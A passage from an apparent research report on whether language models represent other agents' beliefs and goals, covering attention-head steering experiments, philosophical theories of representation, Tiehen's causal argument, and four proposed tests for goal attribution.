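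Other work suggests that part of the process is not specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three tasks in the model Qwen2.5-14B. In the belief task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves to Juniper Lane either after she leaves or while she is watching. In the photograph task, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves. The third task uses computer code in which a program either copies a list or gives it a second name. When the original list changes, the copy stays the same, but the second name refers to the changed list.

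The researchers looked for the attention heads that affected the answers. Attention heads are small components that move information between words. One group responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Individual heads in the first group had similar effects across the three tasks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87.

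Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of these heads towards "out of date", using a direction they had calculated from each task. The table shows how far this moved the model's answers about beliefs towards the old location. The units are logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Task that supplied the direction | Shift in answers about beliefs |
|---|---|
| Belief | 20.9 |
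| Photograph | 23.2 |
| Code | 15.6 |

So a change calculated from photographs affected answers about Alice at least as much as one calculated from beliefs. Transfer from beliefs to the other topics was weaker. The change calculated from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photograph change on photograph questions, and 36% of the effect of the code change on code questions.

If attributing a false belief requires metarepresentation, as Perner argues, it is unsurprising that beliefs and photographs share a mechanism, because a photograph is also a representation. The code is harder to explain this way, because a copied list was never supposed to keep up with the original and so doesn't misrepresent it when the original changes. The heads seem to register only that a stored version differs from the current one, so something else must make the stored version Alice's belief. Sahin and colleagues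 did not find a component specific to beliefs, but they did not rule one out. They also did not test desires, intentions, beliefs that change several times, or stories in which Alice and Bob each have a different outdated belief.

### Whether the activations are about Iris or about words

These experiments find states that carry information and affect answers, but they don't settle whether such states can be true or false. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that a model's activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions. They take five requirements from existing theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all: the states must carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

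One of their examples is a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes of its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The lists never described the board, so the model had apparently learned something about the game that produced them. By analogy, a model might infer people's goals from their writing, because those goals help to produce it.

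Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have goals of their own. A model would have goals only if its outputs were stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal, and the evidence so far, mainly from games, is suggestive but inconclusive. On their view, a model could represent that Iris wants the key even if the model itself cannot want anything.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, uses teleosemantics to question whether models meet the requirement of selection. Initial training selects states that help to predict words, so the paper concludes that these states represent which words tend to occur together. Later training uses human judgments of a model's answers, which redirects the states towards what people believe. On this view, a model's state would represent something like "people would say that Iris wants the key".

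In most stories this makes no difference, because what readers would say about Iris is what the author intended. It matters when people commonly misread someone. For example, a man's friends may all think he is looking for a new job when he is hoping for a better offer from his current employer. A state that matches the friends' opinion is correct if it represents what people would say, but incorrect if it represents the man's goal. The ICML paper adds that a system can be competent, at least at understanding, without states that are directed at the world. A model might therefore help the man equally well whichever of the two its state represents, as long as people usually read him correctly.

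*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises a similar doubt about states that mirror the structure of the world. Similar colours produce similar activations, but people also use the names of similar colours in similar ways, so the activations may mirror how the names are used. A correspondence with the world grounds representation only if the system exploits it and doing so explains the system's success at a task. Williams thinks models that deal only with text could meet this condition, but that this is difficult to show because their tasks seem to involve only text. An assistant that must find out what its user wants has a task that extends beyond the text, since it can produce a fluent answer and still fail the user.

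*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this feature to avoid the objection from training. It proposes that a state's function depends on what people use the system for. Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and the minerals that made it last had a function in the concrete even though the builders knew nothing about them. Likewise, if people deploy a model to help users, a state that contributes by carrying information about a user's goal has the function of carrying that information, whatever the model's training selected. The state then misrepresents the user when it carries the wrong information. The same activation could therefore be about a real person's goal in an assistant and only about the plot in a program for writing novels, just as an oven dial can have different functions in different systems.

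### Tiehen's causal argument

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot attribute mental states at all. The argument has four steps:

1. No system can learn about causes purely from statistical associations. It must start with some causal assumptions.
2. Language models learn from associations and start with no such assumptions, so they do not understand causation.
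3. A theory of mind is a causal theory, with principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
4. Therefore, language models have no theory of mind, and no concepts of belief, desire or intention.

The first two steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with church records from Murcia, Spain, which show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that drought both led people to pray and made later rain more likely. Someone who knows only the association cannot tell whether praying tonight would bring rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) > P(rain) does not imply P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain), where "do" means that someone intervenes to make the prayer happen.

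The argument's weak point is its claim that models have only associations to learn from. Their training text includes reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, producing answers and receiving rewards that depend on them. These facts make it doubtful that Pearl's point about pure associations applies to current systems, though they don't refute the point itself. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about models' causal abilities, and mainly tries to show what follows if Pearl is right.

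Slater and colleagues' results challenge the conclusion more directly. Tiehen holds that a model cannot have intentions about mental states, but GPT-5 usually succeeded when it had to choose interventions that would produce particular beliefs in a character. He attributes good scores on earlier tests to a different kind of mechanism from the human one, and he could do the same here. A model might have learned from text that characters believe what they last saw, and use that rule to plan. But a rule that reliably predicts which action will produce which belief functions much like a causal principle. Better support for Tiehen comes from o3's failure when it had to discover the target's preferences, though that result is for one older model and has other possible explanations.

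Even if Tiehen is right, his argument doesn't rule out goal tracking. An infant or a bystander might identify the right outcome without a causal theory of mind, and so might a language model. The argument also assumes theory-theory and sets simulation theory aside.

### Four tests for attributing a goal

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, says that the field has lacked a formal definition of machine theory of mind, and bases one on a set of principles. One is that a machine should continually update its models of others from experience. Another is that it should use its own thinking to simulate someone when it has no evidence about them. He also expects a machine to explain behaviour, not just predict it. A language model with fixed weights can update its models of others only within a conversation or by using stored notes. Simulating others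 risks attributing the wrong goals to them, because a machine that starts from its own goals may not notice that the other agent's goals differ.

The following tests are this report's own proposal. They are narrower than Cuzzolin's definition and apply to any state that supposedly represents another agent's goal:

- **It belongs to a particular agent.** If Iris wants the key and Noel wants the rope, exchanging the two states should make the model expect Iris to look for the rope and Noel for the key.
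- **It changes with evidence about that agent.** If Iris walks past the key and picks up the rope, the state for Iris should change. The state for Noel should not.
- **It is separate from the system's own task.** Changing what Iris wants should alter what the model expects of her without making it pursue something else. The reverse should also hold.
- **It supports several kinds of inference.** A single change to the state should affect where the model expects Iris to look, what would please her, how it explains her search and what would help her.

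| Test | Evidence for beliefs | Evidence for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Particular agent | met inside models, in stories with two characters | untried inside models |
| Changes with evidence | met for a single change; repeated changes untried inside models | mixed in behaviour; untried inside models |
| Separate from own task | met in behaviour | met in behaviour when the model is told the preferences |
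| Several inferences | partly met | good explanations in stories; untried inside models |

In the first row, the evidence for beliefs comes from Prakash and colleagues. Nobody seems to have exchanged two characters' goals inside a model. *CoSToM* comes closest, since it reads desires and intentions from activations. In the second row, o3 failed to find out the target's preferences by asking. Systems that combine a language model with an inverse planner are better at revising goals, but the language model proposes the goals and a separate calculation revises them.

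Evidence from inside models is scarcest on whether a system keeps the agent's goal separate from its own task. When o3 could see the target's preferences, it usually used them to get its own preferred proposal chosen, so it did not simply adopt them. But this does not show whether it represented the two sets of preferences in separate states. A model might use the same state for "the key is to be obtained" when it wants the key and when it reads that Iris wants it, much as a person may use one motor representation for acting and for watching. It would then need something else to mark whose goal it was. Steering could test whether the goals are separate. If steering the model to expect Iris to look for the rope also sends the dishwashing robot to look for it, the model does not separate Iris's goal from its own task well enough.

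Testing several inferences matters because a state can link Iris with the key without representing that she wants it. The same link might be there if she were trying to get rid of the key. A prediction that she will go to the drawer fits both goals, but she will be pleased to find a second key in her pocket only if she wants the key. A model that represents what Iris wants should get both cases right, and changing that one state should change both answers.
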